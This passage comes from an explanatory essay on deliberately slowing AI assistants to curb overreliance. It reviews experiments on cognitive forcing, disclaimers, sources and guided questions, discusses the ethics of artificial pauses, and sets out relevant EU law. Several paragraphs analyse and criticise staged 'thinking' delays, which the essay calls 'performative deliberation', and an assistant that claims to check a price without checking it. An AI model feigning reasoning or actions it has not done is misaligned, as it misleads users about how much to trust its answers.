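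Two ordinary designs showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of them also showed the AI's confidence when it was low. In the three forcing designs, people waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, made their own choice before seeing it, or clicked a button to see it. A further condition had no AI.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
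| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but people with no AI still did far better on the questions the AI got wrong. Accuracy across all questions hardly changed. The AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, and the averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy on those from roughly 72% to 67%, which would have offset most of the gain on the rest. Forcing didn't significantly reduce overreliance for the complete decision, including the replacement (30% against 26%).

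The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, but on average only about 47 people saw each one, so this is weak evidence that waiting works as well as answering first. The comparison that showed a benefit pooled all three designs, so it doesn't establish that the 30-second wait helped by itself. The best evidence for a plain wait is still Park and colleagues' experiments with slow algorithms.

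Participants in this experiment found the forcing designs more complex, but they trusted them only slightly less (3.72 against 3.91 out of 5) and were only slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 against 3.78). Neither difference was significant. People often cite the experiment as showing that participants disliked the designs that worked best, but that claim is based on correlations. Participants did better when the AI was wrong in conditions that they trusted and liked less. Someone who distrusts an AI will reject more of its wrong suggestions under any design, so the correlation doesn't show that effective friction causes dislike.

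To see who benefited, Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy effortful thinking. Forcing cut overreliance from 77% to 57% in the half who enjoyed it more, and from 50% to 37% in the other half, where the drop wasn't significant. The half that gained more also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the other half did. But the two drops are fairly similar in size, and when the AI was wrong, both halves picked the right ingredient significantly more often with forcing.

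Forcing designs don't always help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. All three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

### Fewer wrong answers accepted, and fewer right ones

Later experiments replaced the simulated AI with language models. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people two hard reasoning questions from the US law school admission test and two photos of jars whose contents they had to estimate. Everyone answered, saw advice from GPT-4o, then answered again. The advice came alone, with a disclaimer, with its uncertain words highlighted, or with the final answer left for the reader to work out.

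The table shows the results for the reasoning questions, leaving out cases where the person's first answer already matched the advice.

| Form of the advice | Overreliance | Underreliance | Good advice accepted minus bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% | 10 points |
| With a disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 27 points |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% | 14 points |
| Answer implied, not stated | 37% | 42% | 21 points |

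Highlighting and implied answers significantly reduced overreliance. People also seemed to reject more good advice, though the increases in underreliance were not significant by themselves. The disclaimer did best on the researchers' combined measure (*p* = .04), but final accuracy didn't differ significantly between any of the groups.

Nothing improved that combined measure for the jars. When the advice left out the final calculation, people followed bad advice less often but also ignored good advice more often. Relative to the time they took on their first attempt, they spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people given plain advice did. Some of them probably decided the arithmetic wasn't worth the effort.

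Everyone in this experiment had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, which is a form of cognitive forcing. People who got plain advice still switched to more than half of the AI's bad answers. Answering first gives people a view to compare with the advice, but these questions were hard and only 36% of first answers were right, so people had little reason to prefer their own.

The disclaimer's success also looks unreliable, since it rests on two test questions. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of this research, found weak and mixed evidence for general warnings. In one experiment it cites, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how they used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular AI tends to fail looked more promising.

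### Questions in place of answers

Unlike a delay alone, a question can direct attention to a likely mistake. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 214 people who reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving their final verdict, some participants identified the assumptions behind the plan, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

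People who looked for assumptions had the lowest overreliance, and those who considered "what if" questions had the highest. That difference was significant, but neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions. The choice of question therefore matters, but asking one may be no better than asking none. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, so a company that chose between the two by user satisfaction would have picked the one with more overreliance.

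Questions might also teach people to find errors on their own. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) tested this over a month. In each of three sessions, 67 people judged whether news items were real, discussed them with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points while people were using it. By week four, their unaided accuracy on new items was 15 points lower than in the first session.

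In some conversations, the chatbot asked guided questions that led people toward a judgment instead of stating one. These questions correlated with slightly lower accuracy on fake news during the conversation (*r* = −.18) and higher accuracy afterward (*r* = .29, *p* = .047). MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* reports that such strategies "initially slowed down performance", but "slowed" here refers to a drop in accuracy, since these figures don't measure time. In the same article, Danry describes the choice between telling and asking as a trade-off between speed and effort.

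This is weak evidence for deliberate questioning. The researchers did not assign the questions at random, and the questions appeared in 40 of what seem to be 48 cases, leaving about 8 for comparison. The researchers also looked at many strategies, so one correlation this close to the significance threshold could easily be due to chance.

But guided questions correlated even more strongly with how well people did *before* talking to the chatbot (*r* = .46). Rani and colleagues suggest that people had learned from earlier sessions, but people who were already good at spotting fakes may have had conversations that invited more questions. The cause of the decline over the month is also uncertain, because the study had no comparison group that judged the news without a chatbot, and such a group might have grown equally tired of the task.

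*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) compared six chatbots, each with a different obstacle, in short writing tasks. One answered only with questions, another asked for the user's own draft first, and a third hid its text after 15 seconds. A fourth required longer prompts, a fifth limited its replies to one sentence, and the sixth showed its answer only while the user held down four keys.

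All six designs made the 24 participants feel more ownership of their writing, and most helped them remember it. The questioning chatbot raised recall from 38% to 78%. Chen and Gero didn't measure whether people caught more mistakes. A task took about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot and more than twice as long with the slowest design, which required longer prompts. Every design also took longer on average than writing without AI.

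### Making the check cheaper

A designer can make mistakes easier to find instead of making users work harder. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the task. Two experiments with language models show that the kind of help matters.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer eight yes-or-no questions with help from an invented assistant called Theta. Half of its answers were wrong. Each answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links to real, relevant sources, or with both an explanation and links.

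| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Time when right | Time when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 63 s | 53 s |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 65 s | 63 s |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 74 s | 83 s |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 78 s | 86 s |

When people saw only Theta's answers, they accepted more of the wrong ones than the right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased acceptance of both kinds of answer. Sources alone increased acceptance of right answers by six points and reduced acceptance of wrong ones. The six-point rise doesn't appear to be significant by itself, but the effect of sources clearly differed between right and wrong answers (*p* = .002).

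Only about 28% of participants clicked on a source when there was no explanation. Those clicks could still account for the ten-point drop in overreliance if roughly one in three of the people who clicked changed their answer. The links also added 30 seconds when the AI's answer was wrong but only 11 when it was right, perhaps because people stopped to resolve a contradiction. A fixed delay adds the same amount of time whether the answer is right or wrong.

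Links can also mislead. People were more confident in their final answers when they had links, even when Theta was wrong, and several said the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible. In real products, some citations don't support the claim, so links could do harm when few people open them.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared ways of checking facts that an AI had extracted from articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. Each of the 162 participants had the full article, three passages selected by a keyword search, or an explanation by a language model. The last two columns are estimates calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates.

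| Help with checking | Time per judgment | Accuracy | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 s | 86% | about 26% | about 9% |
| Three passages | 33 s | 83% | about 19% | about 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 s | 81% | about 60% | about 2% |

People with the passages were 13 seconds faster than people with the whole article and caught at least as many errors, though they seem to have rejected more correct answers. People with the AI explanation were fastest and missed most of the errors, although overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. The time someone spends checking is therefore a poor guide to how well they check.

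Participants read that a different AI would check each answer, but the researchers had asked the model to justify the answer, right or wrong, which gave its explanations an unfair advantage in persuading people. A model that looked for mistakes might have helped. For answers that summarized several parts of an article, people with the full text did best, presumably because three passages can leave out something important.

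Neither experiment compared easier checking with a delay of the same length, so they don't settle which has the larger effect. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that features that make verification easier have more reliable effects, but for sources they rely mainly on Kim and colleagues' experiment, so their review adds little independent support. The case for easier checks rests partly on logic, since the nurse can learn about an allergy by reading one line of the chart but not by waiting.

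### Friction in a conversation

*Better Slow than Sorry* (2025) uses the term "positive friction" for deliberate moves that slow a conversation to get a better long-term result. Such a move might be a question, an explanation or extra information. The task may not strictly require it, and the user may not welcome it. The paper sorts these moves into types and labels them in two collections of task-oriented dialogue.

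Friction can also be meant to make the *system* reconsider its assumptions. Suppose someone tells a voice assistant to cancel "Friday's appointment", which could mean either of two Fridays. If the assistant asks which one, it may avoid a mistake that the user would otherwise have had to catch. This can work even if the user doesn't think any harder, so its success wouldn't show that slowing people down improves their judgment.

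For an action that is hard to undo, the assistant could also state the details and ask the user to confirm them, as in "This cancels your scan at 9 a.m. on Friday the 11th. Should I cancel it?" She can then compare the action with what she wanted without looking anything up, whereas "Are you sure?" gives her nothing new to judge. The agents in the freight calls sometimes took a stray "ok" as agreement to a price, so a voice system should play the whole question before it accepts an answer, and might ask the user to repeat the amount.

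An assistant that only gives information could name its source, say when it is unsure, or send a link to a screen. In speech, every extra word also causes a delay. At 150 words a minute, "according to the manufacturer's leaflet" takes 2 seconds, and "I'm not sure about the dose, so check the packet" takes 4.

Gaiser and Utz's listeners judged answers more harshly when they cited a weak source, but not when they cited none. Naming sources aloud may therefore work mainly as a warning about weak ones, provided the assistant names those too.

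The evidence on expressed doubt comes from text. Participants in Sun and colleagues' fact-checking experiment accepted fewer answers when the model expressed doubt, and Irons and colleagues cite research in which first-person hedging reduced trust in an AI and made users more accurate. Hedging every answer would not help people tell good answers from bad, so an assistant has to express doubt mainly when it is likely to be wrong.

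A link would let the listener read the answer and open its source. But fewer than a third of Kim and colleagues' participants clicked on the sources they were shown, and someone who is cooking or driving would presumably click less. *Believing Anthropomorphism* also found that having the text doesn't remove the effect of the voice. Neither experiment tested a link sent from a speaker to a phone.

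### The price of ten seconds

The cost of a delay depends heavily on how rare the mistakes are. In an invented example, an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and a ten-second delay raises the share of errors that people catch from 30% to 40%. They catch 20 errors instead of 15, and together they wait 10,000 seconds, or 2,000 seconds for each extra error. In general:

> seconds per extra error caught = delay ÷ (share of answers that are wrong × rise in detection rate)

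Now suppose the delay applies only to the 100 riskiest answers, which contain 30 of the errors.

| Answers delayed | Errors among them | Total delay | Extra errors caught | Delay per extra error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 50 | 10,000 s | 5 | 2,000 s |
| Riskiest 100 | 30 | 1,000 s | 3 | 333 s |
| Other 900 | 20 | 9,000 s | 2 | 4,500 s |

Delaying only the risky answers gives 60% of the benefit with 10% of the waiting. Delaying the rest as well adds 75 minutes of waiting for each additional error caught. That might be reasonable for drug doses but would be excessive for restaurant opening hours. Buçinca and colleagues similarly suggest reserving the strongest forcing designs for the few cases where they are likely to help most.

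The calculation leaves out right answers. If the delay also makes people reject just one more right answer in a hundred, they will lose 9 or 10 right answers while catching the 5 errors. The experiments suggest that this is a real possibility, and it could easily be a bigger loss than the time spent waiting.

It also assumes that the system can tell which answers are risky. The subject is a useful guide because mistakes about medicines or money do more harm, but how harmful a mistake would be is different from how likely it is. The model's confidence might help estimate that likelihood, although in Rastogi and colleagues' experiment, giving people more time on an AI's least confident predictions made almost no difference by itself.

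Users may also learn to treat a pause as a sign of risk and a quick answer as safe. If they then catch only 15% of the 20 errors in the quick answers, instead of 30%, they will miss 3 more, which would cancel the entire gain.

Finally, the ten-point rise in detection is an assumption. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources lowered acceptance of wrong answers by ten points, so we can make a rough comparison with the same formula. With 950 right answers at 11 extra seconds each and 50 wrong ones at 30, sources would take about 2,500 extra seconds for each additional error caught, no less than the hypothetical delay. But sources might also lead people to accept about 59 more of the right answers, if the six-point rise is real.

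### People who adapt, leave or can't wait

Most of these experiments are too short to show what happens once the novelty wears off. Participants in the experiments by Buçinca, Bo, Kim, Irons and their colleagues typically spent 10 to 17 minutes on them. At work, people may see the same screen thousands of times. Habituation may be why the Claude Code testers caught fewer dangerous commands after dozens of requests.

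Some of Chen and Gero's participants found ways around the obstacles within a single task. When the chatbot required at least 20 words, one person padded a request with strings of repeated letters and another pasted in the model's own text. Employees required to write a justification could similarly ask a second AI to write it. Habituation should be slower if friction is used rarely, which is another reason to reserve it for risky answers.

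Other users will leave, or at least ask less, as *Worth the Wait?* found. On the French chatbot platform, the chance of a follow-up fell by about 1.3 percentage points with each doubling of the wait. At that rate, adding 10 seconds to a 2-second answer would reduce the chance by about 3.4 points. People also use follow-up questions to check answers, so a delay could prevent some of the checking it was meant to encourage.

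Chen and Gero dropped designs that withheld a response for a long time, because such a lockout seemed disproportionate in a quick exchange of messages and might feel like a punishment. Explaining the wait might make it more bearable, but in the astronomy chatbot study, an explanation didn't reliably make people trust a delayed answer more. An employee who finds the approved assistant too slow may also switch to one with no safeguards.

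Obstacles that are trivial for some people can make checking impossible for others. Someone who can use only one hand can't hold down keys at both ends of a keyboard. In 15 seconds, a person reading 240 words a minute can read 60 words, but a person reading half as fast can read only 30, so that time limit puts people with dyslexia or those reading in a second language at a disadvantage. Even some of Chen and Gero's participants, all aged 18 to 44, hadn't finished reading when the text disappeared. Sources shown on a screen may be useless to a blind person who chose a voice assistant to avoid screens. Each of these users needs another way to do the same check, such as having the assistant read the source aloud on request.

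In an emergency, waiting can cause harm that the formula doesn't include. A parent whose child is choking needs the first instruction immediately, and ten seconds of reflection won't help someone who doesn't know first aid. The assistant could give that instruction at once, tell the parent to call an ambulance, and leave any questions until the parent has started. A parent who asks to double a child's medicine tonight can usually wait long enough to read the label. It is safer for designers to decide in advance which kinds of request must never be delayed than to let users skip a delay by saying that a request is urgent. Users would soon learn to say so every time.

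## Is it defensible to slow an AI down on purpose?

Companies can decide in advance which requests must never be delayed, but they still need a reason to delay the others. A delay always takes up users' time, and it improves error detection only modestly, when it does at all. Whether it is defensible also depends on what the company tells users about it, because the same ten-second pause can give them a chance to think or deceive them.

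### Why a company might slow its own product

A fluent wrong answer feels much like a right one, so users have no reason to slow down when it would help them most. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that if a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, we may seize him, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. A short pause interferes with people much less than seizing them does, and it can come with a warning.

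Other people bear some of the risk too. A nurse who accepts an AI's suggested dose without checking it saves time by risking her patient's health without the patient's consent. Mill's defense of liberty didn't extend to choices that harm others, so the case for slowing the AI down is stronger for her than for someone asking about his own headache.

Competition makes it hard for one company to slow its AI down alone. NYU Tandon describes a "relentless push for speed" in AI, and Tan and colleagues cite research in which people using web search preferred to click on the faster-loading page even when the content was identical. A company that adds a useful pause may lose users right away, while nobody sees the errors the pause prevents. If companies are willing to add pauses only when their competitors do too, a common rule could make them all safer.

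People don't always choose the fastest model, since many use reasoning models that take minutes to answer. But they can see that those models solve harder problems. They may have less reason to choose a model that is slowed down to help them catch mistakes, because they don't know how many they miss.

These arguments suggest that people will check AI output too little if companies and users are left to themselves, but they don't show that waiting makes people check more. They also support showing sources, hiring a second reviewer or building a more accurate model, so a delay has to be weighed against those options.

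### What a delay takes from people

The most familiar objection is that slowing an AI down on purpose is paternalistic. Mill thought it was acceptable to stop a man from crossing an unsafe bridge if he didn't know about the danger and there was no time to warn him. But someone who knows that assistants make mistakes and still wants a quick answer has chosen to take that risk. She may also know more about the subject than the assistant does.

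Adding ten seconds to each of 100 million answers would make users wait about 278,000 hours in total, mostly for answers that were right anyway. Even a delay that short would take 33 minutes a day from a person who sends 200 requests daily.

Some people depend on fast responses. If someone who can't speak uses an AI to compose replies in a live conversation, the others may have changed the subject by the time a reply is ready. Someone who can't use her hands and controls her lights, door and phone by voice would have to wait through every pause, while other people could press a switch.

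The most serious objection is that a pause may raise confidence without raising accuracy, since people can take slowness as a sign of thought. Tan and colleagues warn that novices may be especially likely to trust slow answers too much, while experts stay skeptical. They didn't test this, but if they are right, a pause could do the most harm to the people it was meant to protect. It could also give the company an excuse when a user misses an error, since the company can say it gave her time to check.

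The objection that deliberate delays are paternalistic is much weaker when other people bear the risk or when users can skip the pause. The worry about false confidence is harder to answer, because a pause that only makes answers more convincing isn't a safety measure. How far that worry applies depends on the kind of delay.

### Would it work if the user knew?

Suppose an answer about a drug interaction reaches a nurse after ten seconds. The model may have needed that time to compute the answer. The hospital may have added the delay and told her why, or added it without telling her. Or the screen may have said "Thinking carefully" when the answer was already finished. One way to judge these delays is to ask whether each would still serve its purpose if she knew the real reason for it.

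| Delay | Would it still work if the user knew the truth? |
|---|---|
| Real computation | Yes, if the computation improves the answer |
| Disclosed pause for reflection | Yes, because the user already knows |
| Undisclosed pause | Only if it works by giving her time to think |
| Pause falsely presented as "thinking" | Not for any good reason, because it works through a false belief |

Tan and colleagues suggest that delays from genuine computation may need little justification. That is usually right, but a company could make a model generate extra reasoning that doesn't improve its answers, just to make the product seem thorough. The computation would be genuine, but a user who knew it was useless would have no reason to wait for it.

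Undisclosed pauses are the hardest to judge from outside. Many of Park and colleagues' participants used the wait to form their own estimates, which they could have done just as well knowing the delay was artificial. But if a pause works by making the answer seem carefully considered, users who know it is artificial have no reason to be impressed. Until a company finds out which of these is happening, it doesn't know whether its pause helps users scrutinize answers or only makes them trust the answers more.

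Tan and colleagues cite a classification of deceptive designs that calls the last kind of delay "performative deliberation", meaning hesitation or slow pacing that imitates mental effort and leads users to credit the system with reasoning it hasn't done. An honest label would have to read something like "Your answer is ready, but we are holding it back so that it seems more thoughtful." A travel site that stages a search to benefit from the labor illusion has the same problem, as does a voice assistant that says "let me check the price" but doesn't check it.

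The test has two weaknesses. An honest pause can work less well once people know about it, because a nurse who learns that the pause is artificial may get annoyed and stop using it to think. A dishonest pause might also keep influencing people who know it is staged. When Ziano and Wang told viewers to disregard how fast a suspect answered, the viewers still voted guilty more often for the slow suspects.

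A better test is whether users who knew the delay was deliberate would still have a good reason to respond as they do. A nurse who knows that the hospital added the pause still has a reason to work out the dose herself, but no reason to trust the assistant's dose more because it came late.

### Can deception be good for the person deceived?

Some designers would accept a deliberate delay if it helped the user. In *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013) defend some deception that benefits users as well as developers. They argue that researchers have focused on eliminating malicious deception and ignored useful kinds. Their position conflicts with a widely held ideal of honest design, which Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* connects with the industrial designer Dieter Rams.

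A well-known example is an American telephone exchange of the 1960s that sometimes connected callers to a wrong number when it failed. Callers assumed they had misdialed and tried again. The deception spared them a confusing failure, but it wasted a stranger's time and made callers blame themselves for a fault in the exchange.

Adar and colleagues analyze such cases in terms of motive, means and opportunity, a model borrowed from criminology. Tan and colleagues apply it to response time. The motive may be to encourage reflection or reduce errors, the means is control over what users see, and the opportunity arises because users can't check how long the computer needed. Whether the deception is acceptable depends partly on whether a truthful alternative exists and on how the deception affects trust in the long run.

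Designers who slow an AI down can almost always be truthful about the delay. The hospital can label the pause as deliberate, whereas the telephone company would have had more trouble explaining a switching fault to a caller mid-call. Users who discover that one "thinking" message was fake also have less reason to believe the real ones.

A staged pause could reassure users who reject too many right answers, but it might also lead them to accept more wrong ones. In the earlier example of a hundred answers, user B accepted 72 of the 80 right answers and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. If a staged pause led B to accept half of the rejected answers in each group, B would accept 4 more right answers and 6 more wrong ones. That helps only if rejecting a right answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as accepting a wrong one. The company also judges its own benevolence, and it profits when people like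 its product.

### Nudges, and what makes them manipulative

A pause that leaves people free to choose resembles what Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein call a nudge. In *Nudge* (2008), they define it as a feature of a choice that predictably changes what people do without forbidding any option or significantly changing their economic incentives. They also adopt the philosopher John Rawls's "publicity principle", under which a government shouldn't use a policy that it couldn't defend publicly to its own citizens. A company following this principle could add a pause that it labels as deliberate, but not one that it disguises as processing time.

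The philosopher Luc Bovens objected in 2009 that nudges often work best when people don't notice them. He argued that an alert person should be able to spot each nudge as it happens, and that announcing a policy of nudging isn't enough. By this standard, a label beside a countdown would be enough disclosure for a deliberate delay, but a sentence in the terms of service would not.

A nudge can still work when people are told about it. In 2015, George Loewenstein and colleagues had people fill in a hypothetical end-of-life care form with one option already selected. The preselection still influenced people who were told about it, whether they were told before or after choosing. This suggests that a deliberate delay might also work when disclosed, though a delay is quite different from a preselected option.

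Thaler and Sunstein also note that someone has to design every choice, so some influence is unavoidable. A chatbot likewise has to respond at some speed, and a company that slows it down by buying cheaper servers isn't deceiving anyone. But some reasons for choosing a speed are worse than others. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argued in 2010 that influencing people through flaws in their decision-making can reduce their control over their own choices, even when every option remains open. Unlike a company that saves money on servers, one that adds nine seconds because users will misread the delay is relying on such a flaw.

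Disclosure alone doesn't make a pause acceptable. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, but other philosophers point out that guilt trips and nagging can be manipulative even when they're obvious. An assistant could openly make people wait 30 seconds to cancel a subscription but let them renew it instantly. Everyone would see the delay, but it would still serve the company by wearing people down.

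### What the law requires in December 2026

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems the act classifies as high-risk, and none of the EU rules discussed here requires a delay. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, override them and stop them. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context.

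A provider might choose a pause as one of these measures, but the article doesn't mention pauses. It requires awareness of automation bias, not proof that overseers catch more errors. An on-screen warning might help a provider meet that requirement, even though the evidence that general warnings work is weak.

The article comes closest to requiring friction in its rule for systems that identify people remotely, for instance from their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless EU or national law considers this disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum. Confirming a match takes time, but the rule requires a second judgment rather than a waiting period. Two people who each independently catch 60% of false matches would together catch 84%, but only 60% if the second simply agrees with the first.

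Article 14 doesn't apply yet. A 2026 amendment published on EUR-Lex postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the act, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in certain regulated products, which the National Law Review says include medical devices. The amendment lets providers keep selling new units of a system that was lawfully on the market before its cutoff without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly.

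Article 5, which has applied for longer, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior, according to *Chapter II* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. All the conditions must be met, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. The prohibition took effect on 2 February 2025, according to Latvijas Banka, and further prohibitions followed on 2 December 2026.

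Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that the Commission's guidelines list "temporal manipulation" as a subliminal technique. That phrase might cover some staged pauses. But a fake wait that makes a slogan seem more thoughtful would hardly cause significant harm, while one that helped persuade people to put their savings into a fraud might. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the ban can apply even when a company didn't intend to manipulate anyone.

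Consumer law may apply to milder cases. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers misleading conduct by businesses toward consumers. A fake "thinking" message that persuaded people to pay for a chatbot could plausibly count as misleading. The EU's Digital Services Act also prohibits deceptive interfaces, but only on online platforms, and its ban excludes practices that the directive covers.

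On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the directive. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would prohibit any business from designing its online interface in a way likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers". Article 10 doesn't appear to require significant harm, so it could cover staged pauses that the AI Act does not. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for some infringements.

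According to Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, the proposal also makes clear that continuing to use a service counts as a consumer decision. A company therefore couldn't defend a fake pause by saying that the pause only kept existing users from leaving. Sibony and colleagues leave open how well the act would protect people who use AI agents. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions on the proposal, and its rules would not apply until a year after it became law.

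### A voice assistant, a clinic, an emergency line and a payment

The same pause can be reasonable in one setting and indefensible in another.

| Setting | Who mainly bears the risk | What waiting costs | A pause that might be defensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer voice assistant | The user | A little time on every turn | A short question on risky topics, which the user can skip |
| Clinician's decision aid | The patient | Usually little, sometimes a life | The clinician's own estimate first, for dangerous drugs |
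| Emergency line | The caller | Possibly a life | None before sending help, but a human check before refusing it |
| Payment agent | The user | Usually little | Confirmation of the amount and recipient |

A voice assistant handles mostly trivial requests, so delaying every answer would irritate users for almost no benefit. For a question about medicine, the assistant could ask, "Before I give the dose, what would you expect it to be?" That takes about five seconds to say at 150 words a minute, and gives the user something to do while she waits. If she is asking for her child, someone else is at risk, so the assistant has more reason to insist on reading out a warning.

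A clinician shouldn't be able to skip a check just because she is busy, since her patient bears the risk. But she needs a way to skip it when the patient is deteriorating. The hospital could let her act first and have a colleague review the decision afterward, which would protect future patients even if it came too late for this one.

On an emergency line, failing to send a needed ambulance is much worse than sending an unneeded one, because a dispatcher can recall an ambulance but the caller may not survive without one. If an AI classifies a call as needing an ambulance, it should pass that on immediately. If it classifies the call as trivial, a person should check before anyone turns the caller away. Systems that classify emergency calls are high-risk under the AI Act, so Article 14 will apply to them from December 2027.

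A payment agent can do its work at full speed and stop only before the step it can't undo. Suppose one payment in 500 is wrong, the money is unrecoverable, and the user's time is worth $30 an hour. A ten-second confirmation then costs about 8 cents. If users catch half of the wrong payments, the confirmation pays for itself on payments above about $83. If they catch only 14%, as the testers did with Claude Code's dangerous commands, the threshold rises to about $300.

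For smaller amounts, the agent could announce the payment and send it ten minutes later unless the user cancels. This delays the action but not the answer, so the user can do something else in the meantime. It won't help users who ignore the announcement, so large payments still need explicit approval.

### Conditions for a defensible pause

A company that calls its pause a safety measure should have evidence that the pause helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. Critics could call this too strict, since few designs have passed such a test and people may be harmed in the meantime. That is a good reason to try a pause briefly when the stakes are high, but not to keep one indefinitely without testing it, because a company with many users can run a trial quickly. In medicine, a trial that plants errors to see whether people catch them should use simulated cases, not real ones.

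Users should also be able to tell when a pause is deliberate and what it is for. Disclosure may make some pauses less effective. A company has no right to an effect that depends on users mistakenly thinking the system is working hard. If a pause becomes less effective because users find it annoying, the company has learned something about the burden it puts on them. Disclosure can be very short, such as "Take a moment to check the amount."

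The pause should be proportional to the stakes. But a system often can't tell what is at stake, because a question about dosage may come from a novelist or a frightened parent. It can more easily recognize actions such as sending money, deleting files or ordering a drug, so companies have the best case for pausing before those. For open-ended questions, they should prefer a short warning or a source to a long delay.

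When only the user is at risk, she should be able to skip the pause. Some of the most careless users will skip it, but a mandatory pause can't make them think, and it delays everyone who has already thought about the question. Users can still be warned before they skip, which is all that Mill's argument about the bridge requires. Children are an exception, since they may not understand the risk they are choosing.

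It is better to remove the skip button only when a mistake would directly and seriously harm someone else, as a wrong prescription would. A mistake that injures the user usually affects others indirectly too, because the user may have children to support or need a hospital bed. If such indirect effects were enough to remove the button, no choice would remain private.

A pause shouldn't steer people toward whatever benefits the company. Some options can have longer delays than others, since sending $5,000 deserves more thought than keeping it, but the company should be able to justify any difference by the harm a mistake could do. On that basis, it could not justify making people wait to cancel a subscription but not to renew it.

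Finally, the pause should do better than a check that takes the same time, such as reading a patient's allergies on the chart. A countdown is easy to build, while connecting an assistant to patients' records may take years. That difference can justify a countdown as a stopgap if it has passed the other tests, but it isn't a reason for the hospital to stop building the connection.
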